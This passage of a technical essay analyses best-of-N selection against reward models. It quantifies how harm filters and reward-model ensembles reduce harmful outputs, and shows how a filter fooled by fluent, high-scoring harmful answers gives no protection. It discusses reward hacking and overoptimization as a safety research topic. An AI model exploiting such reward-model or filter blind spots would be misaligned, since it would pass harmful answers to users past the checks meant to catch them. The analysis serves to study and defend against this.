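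There is an error in the formula behind the method. Hsu and colleagues give the weight as proportional to

(1 + (α − 1) × score/λ)^(1/(α − 1))

where λ is the strength of the penalty. This is supposed to maximize the expected score minus the penalty, so as λ approaches zero it should always return the highest-scoring answer. At α = 2 it doesn't. The weight becomes proportional to the score, and if scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, that is exactly the weighting of best-of-two. The formula lacks the prompt-dependent threshold that Huang and colleagues subtract. Without it, the largest weight at α = 2 can never exceed 1 divided by the average score, however weak the penalty. If the experiments used the pessimistic rule in this form, its early plateau may say little about the original version.

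The method may still work well as a heuristic. Its more serious limitation for safety is the one noted earlier, which applies to any method that relies on scores alone.

### Filtering out harmful answers first

A separate harm filter adds information that the reward score lacks. Suppose the filter misses a fraction m of harmful answers and wrongly removes a fraction f of harmless ones, and neither rate depends on the score. Of all answers, pm are harmful and survive, and (1 − p)(1 − f) are harmless and survive. The base harm rate among the survivors is therefore

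pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

If 1% of answers are harmful (p) and the filter misses 10% of harmful answers (m) and rejects 5% of harmless ones (f), the harm rate among answers that pass is 0.11%, about a tenth of the original rate. The filter reduces the odds of harm by the same factor at every score, so the selected answers are also less likely to be harmful. In the example, the harm rate falls from 40% to 6.6% in the top thousandth and from 2.5% to 0.27% for best-of-64. The filter requires few extra draws, since 68 draws yield 64 survivors on average, but users also lose some legitimate answers to false alarms.

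Now suppose the filter catches every harmful answer in the lower half of the ranking but misses all those in the top thousandth. This could happen if fluent, confident writing fools the filter as well as the reward model. The filter now misses only 4% of harmful answers instead of 10%, and the base harm rate among survivors is 0.04% instead of 0.11%. On both measures it looks like the better filter:

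| | Base harm rate after filtering | Harm rate of best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Misses 10%, regardless of score | 0.11% | 0.27% |
| Misses 4%, all in the top thousandth | 0.04% | 2.6% |

The second filter gives no protection at N = 64. It removes answers that best-of-64 would almost never return, and its false alarms slightly increase the share of dangerous answers among those that remain. A developer should therefore measure the miss rate among high-scoring harmful answers, even though they are harder to collect, because an overall miss rate mostly reflects harmful answers with ordinary scores.

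Sampling from the top quarter of the survivors, instead of always choosing the highest-scoring one, protects against this failure. The harm rate is then at most four times the survivors' base rate, wherever the harmful responses that the filter missed fall in the reward ranking. For the second filter, that limit is 0.17%, compared with a harm rate of 2.6% under best-of-64.

### Combining several reward models

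An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and ranks the answers by their average or lowest score. To be selected, an answer needs high scores from all or most of the models. If one model makes an unusual error that overrates a harmful answer, the other models' scores can move that answer down the ranking, which lowers h(u) at the top.

An early study, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), compared single reward models with ensembles under best-of-N, measuring gold reward. Scoring each response by the ensemble's lowest score, or by its average score minus a penalty for disagreement, nearly eliminated overoptimization and improved performance by up to 70%, including when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

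Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members shared some faults. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in the final stage of training.

A short calculation shows why shared errors set a limit. If each model's error has variance σ² and any two models' errors have correlation c, the average of k models has an error variance of

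σ² × (c + (1 − c)/k)

With c = 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 60% of its original value, and no number of models can reduce it below 50%.

Taking the lowest score has the same weakness. In the example, the reward model mistakenly scores 4% of harmful answers in the top thousandth. If five models made such errors independently, only about one harmful answer in 10 million would score that high on all of them. But if every model shares half of these errors, 2% of harmful answers still reach the top thousandth. The harm rate of best-of-64 then falls only from 2.5% to about 1.2%, and adding more models hardly changes it.

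More recent work gives reason to expect reward models to share errors. In the 2026 benchmark of Gui and colleagues, six of the 13 reward models failed on the programming task, even though the six came from five different model families. Gui and colleagues did not combine the models. The other seven might have outvoted the six, but an ensemble drawn mostly from the six would probably have kept the fault. In a 2025 review of remedies for reward hacking, Khalaf and colleagues report that ensembles and other methods have had varying success. Hsu and colleagues recommend ensembles to reduce extreme errors but leave testing them to future work.

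An ensemble of k models requires k scoring passes per answer but no extra generation. Using the lowest score also discards good answers that just one model scores too low. To reduce harm, adding a second model trained on different data, ideally on harm itself, is likely to help more than adding several copies of the first trained with different random seeds.
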